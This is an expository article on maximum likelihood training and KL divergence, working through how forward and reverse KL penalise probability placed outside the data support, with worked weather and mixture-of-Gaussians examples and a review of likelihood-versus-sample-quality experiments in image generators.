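# Maximum likelihood training and probability placed outside the data support

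## What does maximum likelihood training minimise?

Maximum likelihood fits a probability model to data by choosing the model in a given family that makes the observed data most probable. Developers use it to train some models of images and video and to pre-train large language models. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to continue text.

Maximum likelihood training scores a model only on examples that occur in the data, but the model defines a probability for every possible outcome, including outcomes that never occur. The method minimises a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence taken in one particular direction, and this objective determines how far training constrains those other probabilities.

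### Distributions, support and log loss

A probability distribution over a list of outcomes gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The data distribution, p, produces the training examples. The model distribution, q, is the one the trained model defines over the same outcomes. The data support, S, is the set of outcomes to which p gives probability above zero. The off-support mass, ε, is the total probability that q gives to outcomes outside S.

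For text, the support S is wider than one might expect. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines p as the relative frequency of a sequence among all the passages people have produced in a language. People produce many ungrammatical passages, so under this definition an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability. A sentence with high probability is typical but not necessarily correct. Much of what matters in practice therefore concerns outcomes where p is nearly zero, and exact zero is the limiting case.

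When outcome x occurs, the model's log loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gave to x. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 when q(x) is 1, 0.693 nats when q(x) is 0.5, 4.605 nats when q(x) is 0.01, and infinite when q(x) is 0. The loss depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Suppose a town's weather is sunny with probability 0.6, rainy with probability 0.3 and snowy with probability 0.1. A model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

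| Outcome | p | q | Log loss under q | p times log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.416 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.361 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.161 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.938 |

The total in the last column, 0.938 nats, is the cross-entropy: the average log loss of q over days that follow p. A forecaster who knew p and used it would still pay something, since the weather is random. That average, −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the entropy of p, written H(p), and here it comes to 0.898 nats. The difference of 0.040 nats is the price of using q where p is the truth, and it is the KL divergence from p to q:

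KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes, and a term with p(x) = 0 counts as zero. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explain it as the extra length per message that results from using a code designed for q to encode outcomes from p.

Swapping the arguments gives a different quantity:

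KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

In the weather example it is 0.047 nats. KL(p||q) is the forward KL, an average over the data, and KL(q||p) is the reverse KL, an average over the model's samples. Graduate Descent's *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* calls the forward direction inclusive and the reverse direction exclusive, after the kinds of fit each tends to produce.

Outcomes that vary continuously, such as a temperature, need a density instead of a list of probabilities. A density is probability per unit of length or volume, and its integral over a region is the probability of that region. Any single exact temperature has probability zero, so S means the region where the density of p is positive. Densities can exceed 1, so log loss can be negative, which is impossible with a list of outcomes. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval one tenth of a unit long has density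 10 there and a log loss of −2.303 nats. Log loss also depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and adds 4.605 nats to every log loss. KL divergence stays the same because it uses the ratio of two densities at the same point, so the factor of 100 cancels.

### From likelihood to forward KL

Take N training examples x₁, …, x_N, drawn independently from p. Their likelihood under q is the product of the numbers q(xᵢ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which q is best, and division by N gives the average log-likelihood. For a fixed q and a large N, this average approaches its expected value under p, which is Σ p(x) log q(x), or minus the cross-entropy. Now expand the forward KL:

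KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x) = −H(p) + cross-entropy

The term −H(p) does not contain q, so the q that maximises the expected log-likelihood also minimises KL(p||q). *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026), a paper on prediction sets that relies on this result, states that minimising the reverse KL is in general not equivalent to maximising the log-likelihood. This is because the formula for the reverse KL requires the value of p(x) at points that the model produces, and a collection of examples from p does not supply those values.

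The entropy term H(p) does not affect the optimisation, but it is still part of the reported loss. Ermon and Grover point out in their lecture slides, *Deep Generative Models*, that one can therefore compare two models by their log-likelihood, but cannot tell how close either is to the optimum without knowing H(p). In the weather example, one cannot tell from a loss of 0.938 alone whether the lowest possible loss is 0.898 or 0.2.

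*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimates the floor by fitting a curve to the loss as computing power grows, splitting the loss into a constant and a part that shrinks. Under assumptions about the limit of infinite data and computation, the constant estimates the entropy of the data and the shrinking part approximates KL(p||q). The estimate depends on how accurate the extrapolation is. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues more cautiously treat the loss of any trained language model as an upper bound on the entropy, which tightens as the training data grow. They use a bound because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, which soon makes direct counting impractical.

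The argument so far does not assume that any model in the family equals p. If one does, it attains the minimum forward KL of zero. If none does, which statisticians call misspecification, the minimum is above zero and maximum likelihood tends toward the member of the family with the smallest KL(p||q). *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* describes this member as a projection of the true distribution onto the family, and adds that a different measure of closeness would select a different member, with different properties. Aboulalaâ holds that language models are misspecified in general. If that is right, the choice of divergence affects the result however much data there is.

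### The sample and the population

A developer doesn't know the true distribution p and has only a finite sample. The sample's empirical distribution, p̂, puts probability 1/N on each of its N examples. Aboulalaâ complains that expositions of machine learning routinely use one letter for the unknown distribution of the language, the distribution of the corpus and the fitted model. The complaint is fair, because "outside the support" means something quite different for p̂ than for p.

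Maximum likelihood training minimises exactly the forward KL divergence from the empirical distribution p̂ to the model. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* proves this by noting that strings missing from the corpus have p̂ = 0, so the sum over all possible strings reduces to a sum over the corpus, which is the negative log-likelihood up to a constant factor. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the same identity for continuous data, as the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. Strictly, that constant is infinite, because the KL divergence from a set of isolated points to any density is infinite, but this does not affect how likelihood ranks models.

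The town's weather station might record seven sunny days, three rainy days and no snowy days over ten days. About 35 per cent of ten-day periods have no snow. If the family contains every distribution over the three outcomes, maximum likelihood selects the recorded frequencies, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This fitted distribution has an average log loss of 0.611 nats on the ten days, compared with 0.719 for the true distribution p. On future days p does better, with an average loss of 0.898 nats a day, while the fitted distribution has an infinite loss on the first day of snow.

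Maximum likelihood training is only approximately equivalent to minimising KL(p||q), because it averages the loss over a finite sample rather than over p. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average over p for a model chosen in advance, but it is usually too low for a model chosen to minimise the loss on that sample. Developers therefore measure the loss on examples they kept out of training.

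The gap between sample and population is enormous for language. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments a language model uses to build text, allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. A corpus covers a tiny fraction of them. Every valid sentence missing from the corpus lies outside the sample's support, and a model that gave such sentences no probability could only reproduce text from the corpus. To generalise, a model has to place some probability outside the sample.

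Some of the probability that a model gives to events missing from the record is also error. Suppose the station's form has a fourth box, for sandstorms, in a town that never has any, and a model gives 0.1 to snow and 0.02 to sandstorms. The 0.1 is correct, and the 0.02 is off-support mass as defined above, so ε = 0.02. The ten-day record contains neither event, so it gives no basis for treating them differently. Any distinction must come from more data, or from the model family and the way training searches it.

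### Inputs, outputs and prefixes

Most models in use predict an output from an input: a diagnosis from a scan, an answer from a question. Let x now stand for the input and y for the output. The model defines q(y|x), a distribution over outputs for each input, and training minimises the average of −log q(y|x) over pairs in the data. The earlier expansion, applied at each input separately, gives

loss = H(Y|X) + Σ p(x) KL( p(y|x) || q(y|x) )

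where the sum runs over inputs and H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. This is the expected forward KL to which *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* reduces conditional maximum likelihood.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes H(Y|X) to information that is relevant to the output but absent from the input. In arithmetic no such information is missing, so the floor is zero, while for creative writing the floor is high. Code falls between the two. A complete specification determines what a program must do, but programs with different variable names and layouts can all do it, so the entropy of the program as a string stays above zero. Log loss scores the exact string and has no term for whether another string would have worked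 equally well or been useless.

A language model applies the conditional form to each token in turn. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prefix, which is the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and Cagnetta and colleagues write the training loss as the average of −log q(next token | prefix) over positions. The lowest average value it can reach at each position is the conditional entropy of the next token, which falls as the prefix grows longer and narrows down what can follow. Fitting whole texts is therefore the same task as fitting next-token predictions, and Aboulalaâ states that each prefix is weighted in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

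Those weights determine which predictions the loss constrains. At an input x that occurs, the probabilities q(y|x) must add up to 1, so putting probability on an output that never occurs with x leaves less for the outputs that do, which raises the loss. At an input that never occurs, p(x) = 0, so the KL term has weight zero. Suppose the weather model takes the day's temperature, rounded to the nearest degree, as its input. The town never has a reading of 60 °C, so the expected loss is the same whether the model puts 0.99 on snow or on sun for that reading.

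Both situations can arise within one text. Let c be a prefix that has probability zero under p. The total probability that q gives to texts beginning with c is misplaced output probability, and it leaves less for texts that do occur. How q divides that total among the possible continuations of c is a prediction at an input that never occurs, and it does not affect the loss. There are two questions, which need separate answers. The first is how much the loss increases when q places output probability where the data distribution has none, and whether the increase depends on where that probability goes. The second is what determines a model's predictions at inputs that never occur, given that the loss does not.

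## Does the loss penalise probability placed where there is no data?

Maximum likelihood training penalises probability placed outside the data support, but the penalty is weak and depends only on how much probability is there. Published accounts often understate this penalty. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), a review, describes the forward KL as "insensitive" to weight the model places where the data density is close to zero, and infers that likelihood-based methods are most likely to fail by filling in the gaps between peaks of the data. *Stability as a Liability* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repetitive output in language models, states that maximum likelihood imposes "no direct constraints" on the model outside the support of the training sample.

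The loss penalises probability placed outside the data support S, but only indirectly. Every term with p(x) = 0 drops out of the forward KL, but the probabilities in q add up to 1, so any probability q places outside S leaves less for the outcomes inside it.

### The cost of off-support mass

Let q_S be the model distribution restricted to the support. To obtain it, discard every outcome outside S and divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − ε, so that they add up to 1 again. For any x in S, then, q(x) = (1 − ε) q_S(x). Put this into the forward KL:

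KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / ((1 − ε) q_S(x))]

The factor 1 − ε is the same for every outcome, and p adds up to 1 over S, so the factor comes out of the sum as a single term:

KL(p||q) = KL(p||q_S) − log(1 − ε)

KL(p||q_S) measures how badly the model divides probability among outcomes that occur, and −log(1 − ε) is the penalty for probability placed outside the support. *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling* (Baumann, Hein and colleagues, 2026) calls this penalty "support leakage" and writes it as log(1/q(S)), which is the same quantity.

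Suppose the weather model gives 0.58 to sun, 0.30 to rain, 0.10 to snow and 0.02 to sandstorms, in the town where sandstorms never happen. The true frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the forward KL is 0.02034 nats. Almost all of it, 0.02020 nats, is −log 0.98. The other 0.00014 nats comes from slightly wrong proportions of sun, rain and snow.

| Off-support mass ε | Cost −log(1 − ε), in nats | Cost per unit of further mass, 1/(1 − ε) |
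|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 4.605 | 100 |

When a model places a small probability ε on impossible outcomes, the penalty is about ε nats, so producing one impossible outcome in a hundred adds about 0.01 nats to the loss. The penalty becomes large only when nearly all the probability is on impossible outcomes. It applies per outcome, and for a language model an outcome can be a whole text. If half of a model's 1,000-token texts were impossible, the penalty would be 0.693 nats per text, or 0.0007 nats per token. Developers usually report loss per token, so even a fault this large would show up only in the fourth decimal place.

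Baumann and colleagues built a benchmark small enough to calculate all of this exactly. The outcomes are the 4,096 strings of twelve binary digits, and only the 2,048 strings with an even number of ones are valid. If a model spread its probability evenly over all the strings, ε would be 0.5 and leakage would add 0.693 nats to its loss. They also split KL(p||q_S) into a term for dividing probability wrongly between valid strings that appeared in training and those that did not, and a term for errors of proportion within each group. Each training set held 200 strings, so more than nine tenths of the valid strings were missing from it, and a model could learn about those only by generalising.

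### Misplaced mass and missing mass

The formula depends only on ε, the total probability outside the support. Moving the weather model's 0.02 from sandstorms to another impossible kind of weather, or dividing it among a thousand of them, leaves the forward KL at 0.02034 nats. Likewise, if two language models each put one per cent of their probability outside the support, one on fluent sentences and the other on random characters, the loss penalises both equally, though a user might mind one of these faults much more than the other.

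The forward KL is infinite if q(x) = 0 for any outcome with p(x) above zero, and even a near-omission is penalised heavily. If the weather model cuts snow from 0.1 to one in a million and shares the difference between sun and rain in their correct proportions, the forward KL is 1.06 nats. A model that instead puts 0.1 on sandstorms, and is otherwise accurate, has a forward KL of 0.105 nats, about a tenth as much.

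Meng and colleagues are wrong to write that a model may concentrate on part of the training sample "without incurring additional penalty", because a training example with probability zero makes the loss infinite. In their proof, they also rely on normalisation to argue that a model close to the minimum must put nearly all its probability on the training examples, which limits the probability it can place elsewhere. For this, they need the forward KL to exceed ε whenever the model places more than ε of its probability outside the sample. Their lower bound, based on the rarest training example, is too small to establish this when ε is small, but the bound −log(1 − ε) would be sufficient because it is always greater than ε.

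When a model family can't fit the data exactly, maximum likelihood tends to fill in gaps, because the loss penalises probability placed in a gap less than it penalises missing part of the data. Suppose the data fall evenly on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, and the family contains only uniform distributions on a single interval. Any interval that misses part of the data has infinite loss. The best choice is therefore the interval from 0 to 4, which puts half its probability in the gap and has a loss 0.693 nats higher than a perfect fit. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, found the same behaviour when they fitted one round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The fit with the smallest forward KL avoided very small probabilities at any data point and put a lot of probability where there were no data.

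If the family contains p, there is no such compromise. Both terms of the decomposition are zero if and only if q = p, so with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, maximum likelihood selects p, which has no off-support mass. Calling the objective "insensitive" therefore can't mean that off-support mass has no effect on it.

With a finite sample the formula applies to p̂, so the training loss falls whenever probability moves onto a training example from anywhere outside the sample, including from a valid sentence that nobody happened to collect. Baumann and colleagues make a similar point about any objective that fits recorded frequencies one outcome at a time, since a valid string missing from the sample gets the same target of zero as an invalid one. If anything, the penalty on the training sample is too broad. The loss on held-out data, by contrast, rises when a model takes probability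 away from valid outcomes missing from the training sample.

### Can the loss reveal the off-support mass?

Because KL(p||q_S) cannot be negative, the leakage cost is at most the whole forward KL. Solving for ε gives a bound:

ε ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p||q))

A forward KL of 0.1 nats limits the off-support mass to 9.5 per cent, a forward KL of 1 nat to 63 per cent, and a forward KL of 5 nats to 99.3 per cent. On the benchmark of Baumann and colleagues, where p is known, a small Transformer trained by maximum likelihood had an average forward KL of 0.744 nats over 200 runs, which limits its average off-support mass to 52 per cent. A model that ignored the parity rule entirely would place 50 per cent of its mass off the support, so we cannot tell from this limit whether the Transformer had learned the rule. Their best model, a simulated quantum circuit trained on the parities of groups of digits, had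 an average forward KL of 0.385 nats, which limits its average off-support mass to 32 per cent.

The bound is much harder to use for real text, because nobody knows the entropy of p and so the forward KL cannot be calculated from the loss alone. Guaranteeing that at most a tenth of a model's 1,000-token texts lie outside the support requires showing that the forward KL is below 0.105 nats per text, or about 0.0001 nats per token. If the entropy is estimated by extrapolating loss curves, an error of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 10 nats per text. At a forward KL of 10 nats, the bound allows an off-support mass of up to 0.99995.

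Comparing the losses of two models removes the need to know the data's entropy, but it gives only the difference in their total forward KL. The model with the lower loss might place less probability outside the support, or it might place the same amount there and better match the proportions of real outcomes. Where a program can check whether an outcome is valid, as with the parity of a string, it is simpler to sample from the model and count the invalid outcomes.

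### What gradient descent does to an outcome that never occurs

A neural network that chooses among a list of outputs computes a score z_y, called a logit, for each output y. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

q(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all the outputs. Differentiate the log loss on one example with respect to z_y. The result is q(y) − 1 if y is the output that occurred and q(y) if it is not. Averaged over the data, this becomes

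∂(loss)/∂z_y = q(y) − p(y)

Gradient descent moves each logit against the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. This raises the logit of an output whose probability the model underestimates and lowers the logit of one whose probability it overestimates. The average change is zero where q(y) = p(y).

If y never occurs, p(y) = 0 and the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of y is q(y), which is always positive. Each training example therefore pushes that logit down. For a conditional model, this holds only at inputs that appear in the data, because other inputs have no examples to supply a gradient.

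The reduction is proportional to q(y), so it weakens as q(y) falls. In the simplest case, there are two outputs, one of which always occurs, and training can adjust the logits freely. With a step size of 1, each step widens the gap between the logits by about 2q, where q is the probability of the output that never occurs. It takes roughly 450 steps to bring q from 0.01 to 0.001, and another 4,500 to reach 0.0001. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the last, and q never reaches zero while the logits are finite.

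A real network cannot set each logit independently, because the same weights compute the logits for many inputs. An update on one example can therefore raise a logit that updates on other examples had lowered. Once an impossible output has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit, which opposes such a rise, is also only 10⁻⁶.

### Why the location makes no difference

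The log loss uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so statisticians call it a local score. On a sunny day, a forecast of 0.6 for sun and 0.4 for rain has the same loss as one of 0.6 for sun and 0.4 for sandstorms. Their losses differ only on days when it rains.

A score is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true distribution. José Bernardo showed in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) that, with three or more outcomes and some smoothness conditions, the log score is the only score that is both local and proper, apart from versions that rescale it or add terms that do not depend on the forecast. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery discuss the result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007).

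Suppose the loss is some function s of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster chooses q to minimise the expected loss, Σ p(x) s(q(x)), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. If the minimum is at q = p, Lagrange multipliers require p(x) s′(p(x)) to have the same value for every outcome x. With three or more outcomes, two of the probabilities can be chosen independently, as long as their total is below 1, and the condition must hold for every such choice. So u s′(u) must be constant, which means s is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes, fixing one probability fixes the other, so other scores such as (1 − u)² also have their minimum at q = p.

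So another local formula cannot fix the log loss's insensitivity to where the misplaced probability lies. To distinguish a nearly right answer from a ridiculous one when neither occurred, a loss must either use more of the forecast than the probability of the observed outcome, as some other scoring rules do, or give up the guarantee that the true distribution scores best.

### When the data distribution is nearly zero

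For text, the usual case is an event that is very unlikely but not impossible. Let A be a set of outcomes with probability 10⁻⁶ under p, and suppose the model gives it 10⁻³ but has the right proportions both within A and outside it. Then

KL(p||q) = 10⁻⁶ log(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) log[(1 − 10⁻⁶) / (1 − 10⁻³)]

A contributes −0.000007 nats and everything else contributes 0.001000, for a total of about 0.00099. A thousandfold overestimate therefore adds only about a thousandth of a nat to the loss. In a million samples, the model would produce something from A about a thousand times instead of once.

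The penalty for overestimating the probability of A depends on the absolute amount of misplaced probability and hardly at all on the ratio. If the true probability were 10⁻⁹, the model would be overestimating it a millionfold, but the forward KL would still be about 0.001 nats. The penalty for underestimating is larger. If A has probability 10⁻³ and the model gives it 10⁻⁶, the forward KL is 0.0059 nats, about six times what it would be with the two probabilities swapped.

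The arithmetic supports this version of the claim. The forward KL can fairly be called insensitive to the factor by which a model exaggerates a rare event, but it does respond to large amounts of misplaced probability. If the model gave A half of its total probability, the forward KL would be close to the 0.693 nats in the table, almost regardless of p(A).

### A model that is 99 per cent noise

The bottom row of that table, where 99 per cent of the mass is misplaced, is the basis of an argument that Theis and colleagues take from van den Oord and Dambre (2015). Let g be an excellent model of images and n a useless one, such as white noise. Combine them:

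m(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)

To draw a sample from m, draw from g once in every hundred times and from the noise otherwise. The samples are terrible. But n(x) is never negative, so

log m(x) ≥ log [0.01 g(x)] = log g(x) − log 100

and the log loss of m on any image is at most 4.61 nats above that of g. This holds whether or not the noise ever resembles an image.

A loss of 4.61 nats is very little for an image. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over the 3,072 colour values in one photograph, 4.61 nats is 0.002 bits per value. Spread over a text of 1,000 tokens, it is 0.0046 nats per token.

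The trick works only if the model chooses between g and noise once per sample. A model that chose separately at each of 1,000 tokens could lose 4.61 nats at each, or about 4,600 nats in total, so the argument doesn't show that noise scattered through a text would have little effect on the loss. The argument does show that a good loss is weak evidence of good samples, but not that training would produce a model like m. If the mixing weight were a parameter, maximum likelihood would set the share of g close to 1, because g gives real images much more probability than n does.

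Good samples are also weak evidence of a good loss. Theis and colleagues consider a model that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise to each. Its samples look excellent, but it gives new images very little probability. If this model replaces the white noise in m, 99 per cent of m's samples look real, and its loss is again at most 4.61 nats worse than g's. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

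One might take this as a reason to abandon log-likelihood, but Theis and colleagues offer a reply. Many applications start from a real input and ask for something about it, such as a label or some missing pixels. Suppose each component of the mixture also predicts a label y from the image x. By Bayes' theorem, the prediction of the mixture is

α g(y|x) + (1 − α) n(y|x), where α = σ(log g(x) − log n(x) − log 99)

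and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The number α is the probability that x came from g, given what x looks like. For a real photograph, g(x) exceeds n(x) by an enormous factor, so α is practically 1 and the noise component has almost no influence on the label. Before seeing the image the weight on g is 0.01, and after seeing it the weight is nearly 1.

A language model can recover just as quickly. Suppose g has an average loss of 3 nats per token, and the noise picks tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, so its loss is 10.8 nats. Then α is 0.96 after one typical token of real text and 0.99998 after two. The mixture therefore continues even a short prefix of real text almost exactly as g would.

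The reply relies on the input being evidence against the faulty component, so it fails when the fault lies in the answers themselves. For example, a model might respond to every question with a good answer with probability 0.01 and noise with probability 0.99. Seeing a real question doesn't raise the weight on the good answer. The loss is still at most 4.61 nats per answer, even though 99 per cent of the answers are useless. The first few tokens of a genuine answer would shift the weight towards the good answer, but the model has to write those tokens itself. The reply therefore applies much better to classifying a photograph or filling in its missing pixels than to writing a long answer to a question.

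### Likelihood and sample quality in experiments

Experiments on early image generators found that likelihood and sample quality did not always improve together in trained models. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, used normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn random noise into images and whose density can be calculated exactly. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with maximum likelihood, with adversarial training, and with a weighted sum of the two objectives. In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. They judged the samples by the Inception score, which is high when a separate classifier assigns each image confidently to a class and the images as a whole cover many classes.

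| Training objective | Log loss on test images, in bits per colour value | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both combined | 4.21 | 3.90 |

A uniform guess over the 256 levels of each colour value has a loss of 8 bits, so the adversarial generator predicted real photographs worse than a uniform guess. It still had the best Inception score of the three.

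Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, found the same with images of faces. Adversarial training gave more coherent faces than maximum likelihood, but its loss on the validation faces was worse than that of a uniform distribution, while the flow trained by maximum likelihood had a loss of 4.27 bits. All 19,867 validation images had low probability under the adversarially trained model, so a few outliers did not cause the poor loss. The generator had concentrated its probability in a region with almost no volume that narrowly misses real faces, and the forward KL penalises this kind of error, missing mass, the most.

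Neither experiment measured how much probability the models placed outside the data support, and an Inception score is a poor substitute for that measurement. The results also don't imply that one must choose between likelihood and sample quality. On handwritten digits, Grover and colleagues' combined objective did slightly better than maximum likelihood on test likelihood and slightly better than adversarial training on sample quality.

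Later work on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps, suggests another reason why the two measures diverge. In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) combined a model known for realistic images with one known for good likelihood. They used the first at high noise levels, which determine the overall structure of the image, and the second at low noise levels, where only fine detail is left. On CIFAR-10, the image-quality model alone had a loss of 3.21 bits per colour value. Using the second model for just the last 4 per cent of the noise schedule reduced the loss to 3.09.

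That reduction of about 255 nats per image comes from almost imperceptible detail. By comparison, replacing 99 per cent of a model's samples with noise raises the loss by at most 4.61 nats. Most of the variation in image likelihood seems to come from exact pixel values, so a model's likelihood can rise or fall greatly without any visible change, wherever its off-support mass lies. Esfandiari and colleagues report that their merged model matches or improves on both of its components in likelihood and sample quality.

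Other recent results are mixed. Most use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) finds that models with better likelihood often have a slightly worse FID, while *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a likelihood-based objective that improved both likelihood and FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), which studies combining several diffusion models, found no predictable relationship between FID and the training loss.

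*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) attributes the weakness of likelihood-trained image models to a "curse of forward KL", which it claims to break by fine-tuning them with an objective modelled on adversarial training. The fine-tuned models reached record FID scores. Removing off-support mass should lower FID, but FID compares averages over many thousands of images and does not count impossible images, so the improvement could have another cause.

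## What changes when the divergence is reversed?

Reversing the divergence swaps the penalties for the two kinds of error. The reverse KL, KL(q||p), is infinite if the model gives any probability to an outcome that never occurs, but it often rises only slightly if the model leaves out an outcome that does occur. Developers cannot calculate the reverse KL from a set of examples alone, which limits its use against off-support mass.

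### What each error costs

Each outcome contributes q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] to the reverse KL. If p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, that term is infinite. Terms for other outcomes can be negative, but their sum is never below −1/e, about −0.37, so the divergence is still infinite.

If q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, the factor q(x) makes the term zero. The omission still has a cost, because the probabilities in q add up to 1 and the missing probability must go to other outcomes. Suppose q omits outcomes whose total probability under p is δ and keeps the rest in their correct proportions. Then q(x) = p(x) / (1 − δ) for every outcome that remains, and

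KL(q||p) = −log(1 − δ)

This is the forward KL's penalty for off-support mass, with δ in place of ε. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, states that under the reverse KL a model can collapse to a single mode, or peak, "without penalty". This claim overlooks normalisation, as some accounts of maximum likelihood do. The penalty for dropping everything except a peak that holds a tenth of the data is 2.30 nats.

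In the town where it snows on one day in ten and sandstorms never happen, the two directions compare as follows, if the model is otherwise accurate:

| Error | Forward KL, in nats | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.02 to sandstorms | 0.020 | infinite |
| Gives nothing to snow | infinite | 0.105 |

Reversing the divergence also changes which single interval best fits data on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Maximum likelihood chooses the interval from 0 to 4, which includes the gap. Under the reverse KL, any interval that includes part of the gap has infinite divergence, so the best choice is either data interval alone, with a divergence of 0.693 nats.

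### When p is small but not zero

The penalty is infinite only where p(x) is exactly zero, and p(x) is rarely zero for text. For example, a model might give probability 10⁻³ to a set of outcomes A, with the correct relative probabilities among outcomes inside A and among those outside it.

| True probability of A | Forward KL, in nats | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |
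| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.0128 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0010 | 0.0197 |

The reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of 1/p(A). Each thousandfold reduction in p(A) adds 10⁻³ × log 1000, or 0.0069 nats, so p(A) would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁸ for the penalty to reach one nat. In these examples the reverse KL penalises improbable outputs between six and twenty times as heavily as the forward KL does, but both penalties are small, so it is an exaggeration to say that the reverse KL forbids such outputs.

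However, the ratio can be extreme for long texts because token probabilities multiply. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a run of 100 tokens, each a thousand times more probable under q than under p. The ratio for the whole run is 10³⁰⁰, its logarithm is 691 nats, and the run adds about 0.69 nats to the reverse KL. The forward KL still rises by only 0.001 nats.

The location of misplaced probability also matters under the reverse KL, as long as p differs between locations. Moving the model's 10⁻³ from an event with true probability 10⁻¹² to one with true probability 10⁻⁶ reduces the penalty from 0.0197 to 0.0059 nats. But p is the frequency of an event, which is a poor measure of how bad the event is. For example, if p is the distribution of human writing, a popular misconception incurs only a small penalty under either divergence.

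### The gradient on a logit

For a softmax output, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the derivative of the reverse KL with respect to the logit of output y:

∂KL(q||p)/∂z_y = q(y) [ log(q(y)/p(y)) − KL(q||p) ]

The derivative of the forward KL with respect to the logit of y is q(y) − p(y). Since KL(q||p) is the average of log(q/p) over the model's samples, gradient descent on the reverse KL lowers the logits of outputs whose log ratio is above that average and raises those below it.

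If q(y) is 10⁻³ and p(y) is 10⁻⁶, and the model is otherwise accurate, the derivative with respect to the logit of y is 0.0069 for the reverse KL and 0.0010 for the forward KL. The reverse KL pushes this output down about seven times as hard. Suppose instead that the weather model has lowered the probability of snow from the correct 0.1 to one in a million. The derivative for the logit of snow is −0.1 under the forward KL but only −0.0000116 under the reverse KL, so the upward push is about 8,600 times weaker. Once a model has almost stopped producing an outcome, the reverse KL does very little to bring it back. If training estimates the gradient from the model's own samples, snow will also appear in only one sample in a million.

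### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

Let p be an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model q must be a single Gaussian, so it cannot equal p.

The Gaussian that minimises the forward KL has the same mean and variance as p. The mean is 0. The variance is 0.25 within each peak plus 9 for the squared distance of each peak from the centre, or 9.25 in total, which gives a standard deviation of 3.04. This Gaussian puts about 38 per cent of its probability within 1.5 of zero, where p has only about 0.1 per cent.

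The reverse KL has two equally good minima, each very close to one of the peaks of p. The Gaussian centred at 3 with standard deviation 0.5 has twice the density of p wherever it puts appreciable probability, because p gives only half its probability to that peak. Its reverse KL is therefore log 2.

| Fitted Gaussian | KL(p\|\|q), in nats | KL(q\|\|p), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 9.25 | 1.11 | 5.76 |
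| Mean 3, variance 0.25 | 35.3 | 0.69 |

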